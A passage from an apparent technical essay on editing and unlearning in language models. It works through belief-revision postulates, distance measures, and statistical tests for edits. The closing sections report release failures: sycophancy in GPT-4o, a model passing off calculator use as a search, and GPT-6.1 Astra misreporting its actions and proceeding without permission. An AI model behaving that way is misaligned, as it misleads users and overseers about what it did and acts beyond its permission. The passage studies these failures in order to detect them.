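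Drift can be even harder to detect with output divergence if each edit is compared only with the model before it. Suppose a model gives "true" a probability of 0.9, and each of thirty edits lowers the logit of "true" by 0.1. No single edit has a divergence above 0.0013 nats from the model before it, and the thirty divergences add up to about 0.03. After all thirty, the probability of "true" is 0.31 and the model answers "false." Its divergence from the original model is 0.77 nats, about 26 times the sum of the steps. The divergence of a small change grows with the square of its size, so thirty equal steps in one direction produce several hundred times the divergence of one.

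### Staying close to the original model or the latest one

This kind of drift can occur if we limit only the distance from the latest model. We can prevent it by limiting the distance from the original model, but then every earlier edit counts as damage.

The model in the earlier example starts with both of its two weights at 0. The first request is $w_1+w_2=1$, whose nearest solution is (0.5, 0.5), and the second is $w_1=0.2$.

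| How the editor chooses the second edit | New weights | $w_1+w_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Closest to the latest model, meeting only the second request | (0.2, 0.5) | 0.7 |
| Closest to the original model, meeting only the second request | (0.2, 0) | 0.2 |
| Closest to either model, meeting both requests | (0.2, 0.8) | 1 |

Both anchors break the first edit if the editor stops enforcing it, and anchoring to the original breaks it more badly. If both requests stay in force, the choice of anchor makes no difference. With two weights this is trivial, because only one solution remains, but it also holds for larger models when the requests are linear in the weights and the distance is Euclidean. Let $\theta_0$ be the original weights and $\theta_1$ the closest weights that meet the first request. By Pythagoras' theorem, any $\theta$ that meets the first request satisfies

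$$\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2=\lVert\theta-\theta_1\rVert^2+\lVert\theta_1-\theta_0\rVert^2.$$

The last term is fixed, so the closest solution to $\theta_0$ that meets both requests is also the closest to $\theta_1$. The same argument works for a weighted distance like ROME's if the weighting stays the same throughout. This fits Liu, Liu and colleagues' finding that edits made one at a time can match a joint solution if the update accounts for the earlier ones.

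In a full network the requests aren't linear, so the choice of anchor can change the result. It is then safest to compare the latest model with the original on prompts that no edit has concerned, and with the requested answers on prompts within the scope of earlier edits. This matters most after a removal, because the original model still contains the deleted material. Penalizing later divergence from the original on prompts about that material would favor edits that restore it.

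### Order and batches

No procedure can satisfy success for every request and also give the same result whatever their order. If one request is for $p$ and another for $\neg p$, success requires the later one to hold at the end, so reversing the order changes the result. An editor who wants the same result in any order has to resolve contradictions between requests before editing, for example by the date or authority of the source.

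The order of edits can affect the result even when the requests don't contradict each other. Order doesn't matter for conditioning, because conditioning on $A$ and then on $B$ gives the same distribution as conditioning on both at once. But it can matter for Jeffrey's rule, which sets probabilities to values short of certainty. Suppose $A$ and $B$ each have probability 0.5 and are correlated, so that both are true with probability 0.4 and both false with probability 0.4. If we set $A$ to 0.9 and then $B$ to 0.9, the second edit raises $A$ to 0.945. In the reverse order, $B$ ends at 0.945 instead. Alternating between the two requests brings both probabilities to 0.9 in the limit, and gives the distribution closest to the original that meets both requests. Repeated passes through all the facts also helped in the fine-tuning experiments by Yang, Tang and colleagues.

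The result of a series of removals also depends on their order, and removing several beliefs at once is a different operation from removing them one by one. *Parallel Belief Contraction via Order Aggregation* (Chandler and Booth, 2025) gives an example in which we believe that Alfred and Barry are both guilty, and would suspend judgment entirely if we gave up that joint belief. If we remove "Barry is guilty," we also stop believing that Alfred is, but we still believe that if Barry is guilty, so is Alfred. Then removing "Alfred is guilty" changes nothing, by vacuity. If we start with Alfred instead, we still believe that if Alfred is guilty, so is Barry.

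Chandler and Booth favor defining the joint removal as what survives each removal separately:

$$K\div\{p,q\}=(K\div p)\cap(K\div q).$$

Neither conditional survives both, so the joint removal drops them and the order no longer matters. For unlearning, the difference affects which beliefs can return. Relearning that Barry is guilty would restore the belief that Alfred is guilty after the one-by-one removal that started with Barry, but not after the joint removal.

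A batch should list its claims separately. An editor who wants to remove both $p$ and $q$ could remove the single claim "$p$ or $q$," which follows from each of them. Chandler and Booth point out that this removes too much, because we can stop believing each claim and still believe that at least one is true. Removing the single claim "$p$ and $q$" removes too little, since dropping either $p$ or $q$ is enough to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes package contraction, which removes every sentence on a list, from choice contraction, which only has to remove one. A deletion request that names several records should be handled as a package contraction.

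## Choosing when the measures disagree

Parameter distance, output divergence and the scope criterion can select different edits even in a model with two weights. Suppose the model outputs a number from a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean $w\cdot x=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. The feature $x_1$ represents the subject and is 1 if the prompt names Messi, and $x_2$ represents the relation and is 1 if the prompt asks for a player's club. Otherwise each feature is 0. The prompt (1, 1) asks for Messi's club, (0, 1) asks for another player's club, and (1, 0) asks something else about Messi.

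The request is to raise the mean at (1, 1) by 1, so every edit that meets it satisfies $\Delta w_1+\Delta w_2=1$. Let (1, 0) be a dependent question, such as which league Messi plays in. Its mean should also rise by 1, while the mean at (0, 1) should stay the same.

### Three measures and four edits

The smallest parameter change minimizes $\Delta w_1^2+\Delta w_2^2$. Substituting $\Delta w_2=1-\Delta w_1$ and setting the derivative to zero gives $2\Delta w_1-2(1-\Delta w_1)=0$, so the edit is (0.5, 0.5).

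The KL divergence between two normal distributions with variance 1 is half the squared difference of their means. If a share $s$ of the traffic is (1, 0) and the rest is (0, 1), the average divergence is

$$\tfrac12\big[s\,\Delta w_1^2+(1-s)\,\Delta w_2^2\big].$$

The same substitution gives $s\,\Delta w_1=(1-s)(1-\Delta w_1)$, so $\Delta w_1=1-s$ and $\Delta w_2=s$. The edit is (0.1, 0.9) when 90 percent of the traffic is on (1, 0), and (0.9, 0.1) when the shares are reversed. ROME's formula gives the same two edits if its sample of keys comes from this traffic. Adding (1, 1) to the traffic doesn't change these edits, because every edit that meets the request changes the mean at (1, 1) by the same amount. For the same reason, KL on the new task, which Shenfeld and colleagues used to predict forgetting, is 0.5 for every such edit and can't distinguish between them.

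The scope criterion requires no change at (0, 1), so $\Delta w_2=0$, and the request then forces $\Delta w_1=1$. The traffic plays no part.

| What the editor minimizes or requires | $\Delta w$ | Request (1, 1) | Dependent question (1, 0) | Unrelated subject (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter distance | (0.5, 0.5) | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Average KL, 90% of traffic on (1, 0) | (0.1, 0.9) | +1 | +0.1 | +0.9 |
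| Average KL, 90% of traffic on (0, 1) | (0.9, 0.1) | +1 | +0.9 | +0.1 |
| Scope criterion | (1, 0) | +1 | +1 | 0 |

Minimizing output divergence preserves the answers to frequent queries. When most users ask about Messi, it leaves his league almost unchanged and shifts other players' clubs instead. The scope edit is the only one that gets all three answers right, but its average divergence is 0.45, ten times the minimum of 0.045. The scope criterion preserves answers that are irrelevant to the request, however rarely users ask for them. Minimizing parameter distance does not specifically preserve either kind of answer. It splits the change evenly between the two weights only because both affect the requested output equally.

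Averaging the divergence over only the out-of-scope prompts, here (0, 1), also selects (1, 0). This requires the editor to know beforehand which prompts are out of scope.

### When no edit meets the scope criterion

Now let (1, 0) be the query for Messi's birthplace, which should stay the same. The requested edit still requires $\Delta w_1+\Delta w_2=1$, but preserving the birthplace requires $\Delta w_1=0$ and preserving the other player's club requires $\Delta w_2=0$, so no edit meets all three conditions.

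The editor can accept an error in the birthplace with (1, 0) or in the other player's club with (0, 1). Spreading the error gives (1/3, 1/3), which raises the requested mean by only 2/3 and shifts each of the others by 1/3. The three errors always add up to at least 1, so no edit can have a worst error below 1/3. A fourth option is to change the architecture by adding a weight on the product $x_1x_2$. This product is 1 only at (1, 1), so the new weight can make the requested change without affecting the others. The patches of Fu and Li work in a similar way, but they make the model larger, and the correction may be too narrow to cover paraphrases.

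Near-conflicts can be worse than outright conflicts, because an edit that satisfies both requirements exists and an optimizer will find it. Suppose the only protected prompt is (1, 0.9), which the model represents almost like the request, as some models do with Pittsburgh and Portsmouth. Solving $\Delta w_1+\Delta w_2=1$ and $\Delta w_1+0.9\,\Delta w_2=0$ gives (−9, 10). This edit gets both listed prompts exactly right, but it lowers the mean at (1, 0) by 9 and raises the mean at (0, 1) by 10. Even if we let the protected mean move by 0.5, the smallest edit is (−4, 5).

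Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, not Deleted*, prove a general version for removals. Suppose a layer represents features A and B by two directions whose cosine is $\rho$. A linear edit that preserves A's direction exactly and removes B's exactly must amplify some input by at least $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, which is 2.3 for $\rho=0.9$ and 7.1 for $\rho=0.99$. If the edit may amplify inputs by at most $K$, then

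$$\delta+|\rho|\,\varepsilon\ \ge\ 1-K\sqrt{1-\rho^2},$$

where $\delta$ is an upper limit on the error in A and $\varepsilon$ an upper limit on what remains of B, both as fractions of the original. When the two directions are the same or exactly opposite, this becomes $\delta+\varepsilon\ge1$, so each gain in removing B allows an equal loss in A.

The same square root limits factual edits. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers an edit to one matrix that must leave another fact's value unchanged. If the two facts' keys have cosine 0.9, an edit of bounded strength can change the target's value at most 44 percent as much as it could if the keys were perpendicular. Language models are thought to represent more features than their layers have dimensions, which would make such overlap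 unavoidable. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a conflict between generalization and locality from this, assuming nearly orthogonal features, but doesn't conclude that editing is useless.

An editor can test for a conflict during training. In the method of Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, each step has length at most $R$ and must raise the loss on the forgotten data by at least $Q$. Let $g_f$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the losses on forgotten and retained data, with an acute angle $\varphi$ between them. To first order, the largest gain that doesn't harm the retained data comes from moving along the part of $g_f$ perpendicular to $g_r$, and equals $R\lVert g_f\rVert\sin\varphi$. Harm is therefore unavoidable exactly when

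$$Q>R\,\lVert g_f\rVert\sin\varphi.$$

If each step must achieve half the largest gain its length allows, harm begins when the cosine of the two gradients exceeds 0.87. If a tenth is enough, harm begins only above 0.995. The test doesn't apply to large steps, but the developer can use it to tell when another small step will cause harm.

How often such conflicts arise depends partly on how the developer trained the model. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six 254-million-parameter models on Wikipedia. For part of the training, which varied by model, biology articles could update only a small reserved set of weights. This separated biology from other subjects in the models' internal representations. They then removed biology from every model with each of three unlearning methods. Under two of the methods,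 the most separated models lost about a quarter as much on other subjects as the least separated one for the same amount of forgetting. Under the third, the advantage was only 1.3-fold, with overlapping error bars. The training procedure may have changed more than the separation, but the data and the unlearning methods were the same for all six models.

### Rules for combining the measures

A single measure makes an edit easy to specify and compare with others. It is enough when the measure is itself the requirement, as in a proof that the edited weights lie close to those of a retrained model. Otherwise, each measure leaves out something that another could cover. The scope criterion comes closest to what an editor wants, but in practice it controls only the listed prompts, and (−9, 10) shows what can happen on the others.

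A weighted sum adds the measures using fixed coefficients. *Reinforcement Learning for Neural Model Editing* (2026), for example, rewards an editing agent for a weighted combination of general performance and success at the edit, such as no longer recognizing the digit 7. The sum yields an answer even when the measures conflict, and ordinary training software can minimize it.

The weights are hard to choose. In the original two-feature example, suppose the editor enforces the request and adds to the average KL a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\Delta w_2^2$ for changing the unrelated subject. When 90 percent of the traffic is on (1, 0), the minimum is at $\Delta w_2=0.9/(1+\lambda)$. With the shares reversed, it is at $0.1/(1+\lambda)$. Limiting the unwanted change to 0.01 takes $\lambda=89$ in the first case and $\lambda=9$ in the second, so a weight that works for one deployment can be too small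 for another.

For some problems, no weighted sum of the two measures selects the best permitted edit. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives an example that we can put in editing terms. Let $x$ range from 0 to $\pi/2$, let $\sin x$ be the damage an edit does and $\cos x$ the part of the request it leaves undone, and let the maximum permitted damage be 0.5. The best permitted edit is $x=\pi/6$, which leaves 0.87 undone. But the weighted sum $\cos x+c\sin x$, where $c$ is the weight on damage, is always lowest at an end of the range. Minimizing it gives the complete edit, with twice the permitted damage, when $c<1$, and no edit when $c>1$.

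Ramirez and colleagues recommend stating the limit as a constraint and letting the weight adjust during training, so that it rises while the model violates the limit and falls when the model is well within it. They compared fixed and adjustable weights on a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 percent. None of 20 fixed weights came within a percentage point of that target, though a finer search might have found one that did. With the adjustable weight, 15 of 20 settings hit it. Accuracy was 84 percent, compared with 74 percent for the closest fixed weight. They acknowledge that a weighted sum suits preferences, where no particular level is required, that constrained training can oscillate, and that a model can meet a constraint on its training prompts but break it on new ones.

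The third rule is an order of priority. The editor makes success and scope into constraints, minimizes output divergence among the edits that meet them, and uses parameter distance to break ties:

$$\min_{\theta'}\ \mathrm{KL}_{\text{out}}(\theta,\theta')\quad\text{subject to}\quad\text{request error}\le\varepsilon_1,\quad\text{scope error}\le\varepsilon_2.$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{out}}$ averages only over out-of-scope prompts. In the original two-feature example, the constraints alone determine the solution (1, 0) when both tolerances are zero. Parameter distance matters if the model has a third weight, for a feature that appears in no sampled prompt. Neither the constraints nor the divergence restricts that weight, so the parameter-distance tie-break leaves it unchanged.

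Like other rules that pick the closest model meeting the request, this one satisfies vacuity, and it satisfies success whenever the constraints can be met. Extensionality can still fail, but only on prompts outside the sample, where parameter distance breaks ties. Another advantage is that the tolerances are in units a reviewer can check, whereas lowering a coefficient can be mistaken for routine tuning.

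One drawback of a strict order is that it accepts any amount of harm at a lower level for a small gain at a higher one, as with (−9, 10). The tolerances reduce this problem, but someone has to choose them. The rule also provides no solution when the constraints conflict. Huang and colleagues handle such conflicts by adding a gate to their editor. It first plans the internal changes for the request and its consequences, then declines the edit if the plan fails to produce the requested answer or misses too many of the dependent ones. The developer then has to relax a constraint openly or put the new fact in the prompt.

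Unlearning researchers disagree about whether forgetting or retention should come first. In *BLUR*, Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues (2025) put forgetting first, citing privacy law, and reject the reverse order as a poor choice conceptually and in their experiments. They found that with fixed weights on the two losses, the training steps of one common method kept switching between favoring forgetting and favoring retention. Their toy example has a retention loss of $(\theta-2)^2$ and a forgetting loss of $|\theta-1|+|\theta+1|$, which is lowest anywhere from −1 to 1. Putting forgetting first gives $\theta=1$. A weighted sum with weight 0.5 on forgetting gives $\theta=1.5$, which leaves forgetting incomplete. However, any weight of 1 or more also gives $\theta=1$, so the example shows only that a weight can be too small.

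*Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (Entesari, Hatami and colleagues, 2025) puts retention first. Its method forgets as much as it can while letting the loss on retained data rise by at most a stated fraction. Both teams tested on the MUSE benchmark and report results that match or beat those of earlier methods, so the experiments don't show which goal should come first. That choice should depend on which failure the requester can't accept.

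Whichever demand comes first needs a specific target level. For example, "forget as much as possible, then preserve the rest" has no solution under the loss that gradient ascent uses, because that loss keeps falling as the probability of the forgotten text approaches zero.

### Four requests

The table applies these rules to four common requests.

| Request | Postulates to require | Postulates to drop or relax | Governing measure |
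|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correction | Success; vacuity across all in-scope questions; extensionality | Parikh's relevance axiom | Scope criterion |
| Changed refusal policy | Success as a rate; vacuity at that rate | Success on every example; P4 | Output divergence outside the policy, after limits on refusal rates |
| Deletion of a person's data | Success for every listed record; no unusual return after further training | Recovery; inclusion; vacuity judged by outputs | Divergence from the retrained reference model |
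| Removal of a hazardous capability | Success under rewording and further training; extensionality in a stricter form | Recovery; vacuity judged by outputs; exact preservation of neighboring subjects | Scope criterion, with a budget for losses nearby |

Suppose an editor needs to correct a model that names Smith as a country's prime minister, when Smith never held the office and Jones has held it for three years. The source is reliable, so the editor can require success. Vacuity should cover every in-scope question, including who was in office last year. Together, the two postulates guarantee that repeating the request changes nothing further, a property that Schwind and colleagues call idempotence. A list of answers to preserve works better here than Parikh's axiom, which can protect an outdated consequence that uses different words.

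The scope criterion has to take priority, since much of the wanted change lies in an edit's consequences, and current editors handle those badly. Huang and colleagues used RippleEdits to test five editors on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. On average, the editors updated 62.5 percent of the related facts that should have changed, and they replaced 64.7 percent of the correct answers that should have stayed the same with wrong ones. Making more of the wanted changes doesn't necessarily mean doing more damage. GLAME, which uses a knowledge graph, made the most wanted changes (68.2 percent) and did the least damage (54.5 percent), while AlphaEdit scored 66.8 and 71.2 percent. Anyone editing a model should therefore set separate tolerances for missed changes and for damage.

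The list of answers to preserve should include facts that have nothing to do with prime ministers. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* uses the cosine similarity between the model's internal states for two facts at a single layer to predict which of these facts are at risk. Across three models and five editing methods, the rank correlation between this similarity and the size of the side effects ranged from 0.70 to 0.92. The calculation needs no trial edit, so the editor can rank thousands of facts beforehand and add those most at risk to the list.

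Suppose a developer wants to change a model's refusal policy so that it starts answering questions about how locks work but keeps refusing requests for help with burglary. No fact has changed, and a policy is neither true nor false, so the editor can't use consistency with the model's other beliefs as a guide. The editor receives the request as examples, and annotators will disagree about some of them, so the editor should define success as a rate, such as refusing at most 2 percent of the questions the new policy permits.

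P4 should be dropped for the same reason. Under P4, examples that the edited model already handles correctly add nothing to the request. But when labels are noisy, the editor may need nine such examples to outweigh a tenth that is mislabeled.

Prompts that the model must still refuse need a separate limit. If the refusal rate on burglary requests falls from 99.9 to 99 percent, the model helps ten times as often, yet its most probable response is still a refusal and the KL divergence is only 0.007. Once the limits are met, output divergence is the right measure for everything else, because comparing only the top answers would miss gradual changes in tone and willingness to help. The editor should compute it on prompts outside the policy's subject, because in the experiments by Kaczér and colleagues, a KL penalty on the prompts that had to change blocked much of the wanted learning. *From Narrow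 Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that reducing refusals on one topic could damage a model's alignment in other domains, and that including retained examples from those domains in the training largely repaired the damage.

When a developer deletes a person's data, the standard is a reference model retrained without that data, so closeness to the original model is no longer the right measure for anything the data affected. Recovery should not be required because it would bring deleted details back, and inclusion should not be required because the reference model can violate it. Under vacuity, the developer can skip the edit if training records show that the person's phone number was never in the data, but a test in which the model doesn't produce the number is not enough.

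*From Dormant to Deleted*, by Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, shows that accuracy measured right after unlearning can be misleading. They removed unusual airplane pictures from image classifiers small enough to retrain without those pictures, which gave them a true reference model. After unlearning, accuracy on the removed pictures was around 50 percent, the same as for the reference. They then fine-tuned the models on retained pictures only. With many of the methods, accuracy on the removed pictures rose to nearly 100 percent, while the reference model stayed at 50. For typical pictures, the unlearned models behaved much like the reference, presumably because the remaining pictures teach a classifier the same thing. A private phone number is more like the unusual pictures, since nothing else in the training data predicts it.

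The models that best resisted the return of deleted material were far from the original in weight space, and adding a term that pushed the weights away made unlearning more durable. Limiting parameter distance can therefore make deletion less durable. But the relation was much weaker in the language-model tests of *Distance Is Not Enough*, so these results don't justify treating distance as a goal.

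Forgetting should take priority here, as Reisizadeh and colleagues argue, but only down to the level of the reference model. Entesari and colleagues point out that even retraining doesn't push the loss on forgotten data to the extremes that some methods aim for. Making a person's real number less probable than any random number doesn't make a model more like one that never saw it. If the developer can't reach the reference level with an acceptable loss elsewhere, they can either accept a larger loss or retrain.

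**Removal of a hazardous capability.** The reference model is hard to define because, as Siddiqui and colleagues note, nobody can draw a clear line between general biology and the knowledge needed for a biological weapon, or identify every training text that contributed to that knowledge. The developer therefore has to define the scope by hand, with tests for what must be removed, tests for what must be kept, and a limit on losses in between. It is unrealistic to expect neighboring subjects to be preserved exactly. When Wybitul and colleagues removed biology, the model lost more ability in medicine and chemistry than in distant subjects, partly because the unlearning methods used no text on either.

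Success has to hold under rewording and after further training, because a model can stop producing an output but keep the capability. Samanta and colleagues showed this with small networks that compress 16 features into four numbers and then reconstruct them. Features A and B shared one axis in opposite directions. The researchers scored detection of B by the probability that an input with B gets a higher B output than an input without it, so 0.5 is chance.

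| State of the network | Detection of B | Error on A |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.85 | 0.020 |
| After removing B's direction | 0.50 | 0.046 |
| After training only the output layer to suppress B | 0.50 | 0.020 |

After suppression, restoring a single number, the original bias of the B output, brought detection of B back to 0.82, even though suppression looks like the better edit because it silences B without harming A. When the team also let training change the internal representation, restoring the bias no longer helped, but more flexible detectors still found traces of B.

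Extensionality therefore needs a stricter notion of equivalence, under which two models are equivalent only if they behave alike both before and after the same further training. Output divergence from the original model can still be used to limit damage on subjects far from the hazard, but parameter distance should not be used, since removing the remaining hazardous knowledge may require large changes to the weights.

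Which measure should take priority depends on how the developer will release the model. If the developer plans to release the weights, the removal test should come first, and the developer should not release a model that fails it, because anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them. If users can reach the model only through a service that also filters its answers, the developer can reasonably fix the retention budget first, as Entesari and colleagues do, and remove as much as that budget allows.

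## Checking an edit before and after release

An editor can turn each required postulate into a test. Ideally, the editor sets the pass condition before making the edit and tests with prompts that were not used in the editing procedure.

| Postulate | Test | Example of a pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Ask for the new answer in many wordings and let the model write until it stops | At least 98 percent of replies give the new answer and don't contradict it later |
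| Vacuity | Run the same edit again on the edited model | No answer changes on the test prompts |
| Extensionality | Go back to the original model and make the edit from a reworded request | The two edited models disagree no more often than two runs of the same wording |
| Preservation | Compare the edited model with the original on out-of-scope prompts | At most 1 percent of answers change in any subject |
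| Consistency | Ask about a claim, its negation and its combinations with other claims | The probabilities are compatible with each other |

Running the same edit twice is a vacuity test that is easy to pass, because the first run has usually pushed the new answer's probability close to 1, which leaves little for the second to change in the weights. A harder test is to edit in a fact that the original model already answered correctly, but with a probability of only 0.8.

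Training is random, so even the same wording produces slightly different models, and the extensionality test therefore needs a baseline. The rewordings should include double negations as well as synonyms. The tester can also rescale some neurons without changing any output, as in the earlier example, and repeat the edit on the rescaled model.

"Preservation" here means that unrelated answers stay the same. Logicians also use the word as another name for vacuity, as *Revisable Justified Belief* notes.

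For consistency, it is a mistake to count a claim as accepted whenever its probability passes a threshold. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) gives an example with four equally probable worlds and a threshold of 0.75. One claim is true in the first three worlds and another in the last three, so each reaches the threshold, but their conjunction has a probability of only 0.5. The model would seem to accept two claims and reject their conjunction, although its probabilities are perfectly coherent. A better pass condition is

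$$P(A)+P(B)-1\ \le\ P(A\wedge B)\ \le\ \min\big(P(A),P(B)\big).$$

### What no finite test can establish

A single counterexample shows that a language model violates a postulate, but for most postulates, no number of passed tests can show that the model satisfies them, because they cover more cases than anyone can test. R5 and R6, which *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically* (2021) lists as KM5 and KM6, apply to every further sentence that someone might add to the request. The Darwiche–Pearl postulates apply to every possible second message, extensionality applies to every equivalent wording of the request, and consistency applies to everything that follows from what the model accepts.

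Small classifiers are an exception because a computer can check every case. The bank's loan classifier has 16 possible profiles and therefore 65,536 possible sets of new examples. P4 compares two such sets, so checking it for one classifier takes about 4.3 billion comparisons.

An editor can establish that an edit to a language model succeeds on a fixed list of prompts by computing the model's most probable answer to each. If the second run returns exactly the same weights, vacuity holds for that one request. Any broader guarantee requires a proof about the editing procedure.

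### AGM-Bench

*AGM-Bench* (2026) tests seven language models against six AGM postulates and the Darwiche–Pearl postulates, using 2,400 synthetic scenarios of controlled logical complexity. All seven satisfied success and consistency at high rates but systematically violated inclusion and preservation. They usually accepted the new information without contradicting themselves, but their other conclusions changed more than they should have.

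The models did worse over a series of revisions. They kept information that a later message had retracted and dropped beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect. Two models trained to reason at length, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled single revisions better than ordinary chat models but got worse faster over a series. Both date from early 2025, so newer models may do better.

In these tests, the new information is in the prompt and the weights never change. A model could therefore pass every scenario and still be badly damaged by a weight edit. The benchmark is a useful template for testing edits, but its scores don't measure how well any editing method works. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (2026) also tests revision in context, and adds irrelevant information that the model should ignore. Someone testing an edit could similarly put unrelated text before questions about the edited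 fact.

If an editor adapts such tests, the one for inclusion will often rule nothing out. *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* (2023) states inclusion for revision as $K*p\subseteq K+p$. When $p$ contradicts the old beliefs, as most edit requests do, $K+p$ contains every sentence, so any result satisfies inclusion. The editor then needs a separate test on out-of-scope prompts to check that unrelated answers are preserved.

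### How many clean prompts are enough

Suppose an edit causes a failure on a share $p$ of prompts, and a tester draws $n$ prompts independently. The chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln0.05}{n}\approx\frac3n.$$

After 300 prompts without a failure, the tester can rule out failure rates above about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. A rate of 0.5 percent is still quite possible, since a model with that rate would pass all 300 prompts 22 percent of the time. If one of the 300 prompts fails, the upper limit rises to about 1.6 percent ($4.7/n$, where $n$ is the number of prompts).

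These limits are weak for a widely used model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives a figure of 500 million weekly ChatGPT users in 2025. If each sent one message a week, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 50,000 failures a week. Ruling out that rate takes 30,000 test prompts without a failure.

The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent and that the grader notices every failure. If 300 prompts are really 30 questions in ten wordings each, they may be worth little more than 30 independent prompts, which would give a limit of nearly 10 percent. If the grader misses half of all failures, the limit doubles to $6/n$. The limit also applies only to the kind of prompt in the sample, so finding no failures on geography prompts puts no limit on the failure rate for medical ones.

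Testing many subjects separately takes more prompts per subject. Suppose an edit causes failures on 1 percent of prompts in each of 20 subjects. With 300 prompts per subject, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one subject will show no failures. To be 95 percent confident about all 20, the tester can divide the 5 percent risk equally among them. If a subject shows no failures in $n$ prompts, the upper limit on its failure rate is then $\ln(20/0.05)/n\approx6/n$, so ruling out a 1 percent rate takes 600 prompts per subject instead of 300.

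### Averages and worst cases

An average failure rate, like average output divergence, can hide a change concentrated in a small share of responses. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins in their metaphors. Users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality received 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions. Mentions were about 27 times as frequent in those responses as in ChatGPT's responses overall, and about 78 times as frequent as in all other responses.

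A report should therefore give the worst subject's result as well as the average. But the worst of many small samples will look bad by chance. If an edit causes failures on exactly 1 percent of prompts in each of 100 subjects, and the tester tries 30 prompts in each, there is a 97 percent chance that some subject will have at least two failures, an apparent failure rate of 6.7 percent or more. The tester should retest the worst subject on fresh prompts and report both results.

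### Replaying real conversations

To estimate how often failures will occur in use, the tester needs prompts that resemble real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take recent conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. They use another model to grade the replies for known kinds of misbehavior and an automated audit to check for new ones. After release, they repeat the same measurements on real conversations to see how accurate the forecasts were.

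OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analyzed about 1.3 million conversations with models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Among kinds of misbehavior whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, its replays predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming no change from the previous model did about as well overall.

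The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking," in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the test environment and the real one.

Replaying conversations suits model editing because the original and edited models can answer the same messages. Replays are also harder to recognize as tests than traditional evaluations are. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of replayed conversations as evaluations, close to the 5.4 percent for real ones, but recognized traditional evaluations almost every time. The method can't measure behavior that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, so an editor still needs targeted tests for rare but serious failures. Editors without access to private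 conversations can use public ones. With 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

### Releases that changed more than intended

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), the company wanted to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective. Instead, the model became sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

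OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why its checks didn't stop the release. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results. It finished the rollout on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and on Monday began a rollback that took about a day.

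The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial by itself, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was a much broader change than a targeted edit, but the same problem can arise when an editor tests edits one at a time and releases them together. More test prompts of the existing kinds wouldn't have helped, because none of the tests measured sycophancy.

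The goblin case is more like a failed edit, because OpenAI intended to change the model's behavior only under one condition. During training, OpenAI rewarded a playful style when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. The reward also happened to favor replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins in 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited. As these mentions increased under the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it.

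Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1, which didn't seem alarming at the time. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, and some of its training data contained goblins. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4. An editor therefore has to keep checking later models if their training data includes an edited model's outputs.

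A change to the prompt can also have side effects. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to its coding tool, Claude Code, that limited the length of the model's replies. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that one evaluation in a broader set then showed a 3 percent drop, and the company removed the instruction four days after releasing it. Small declines like this are hard to detect. If a change lowers the share of tasks a model completes from 80 to 77 percent, a tester needs about 2,900 tasks per version for an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result. Giving both versions the same tasks usually reduces that number.

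In September 2026, OpenAI found safety problems in GPT-6.1 Astra and cancelled its release. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less lazy than its predecessor but worse in two respects: it wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had promised to treat behavior such as deception as a reason to block a release, even when other results looked good.

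### What to publish with an edit

After the same episode, OpenAI also promised to describe known limitations when it announces minor updates. For a targeted edit, a short record is enough. The example below uses invented results for the change of president in Mexico.
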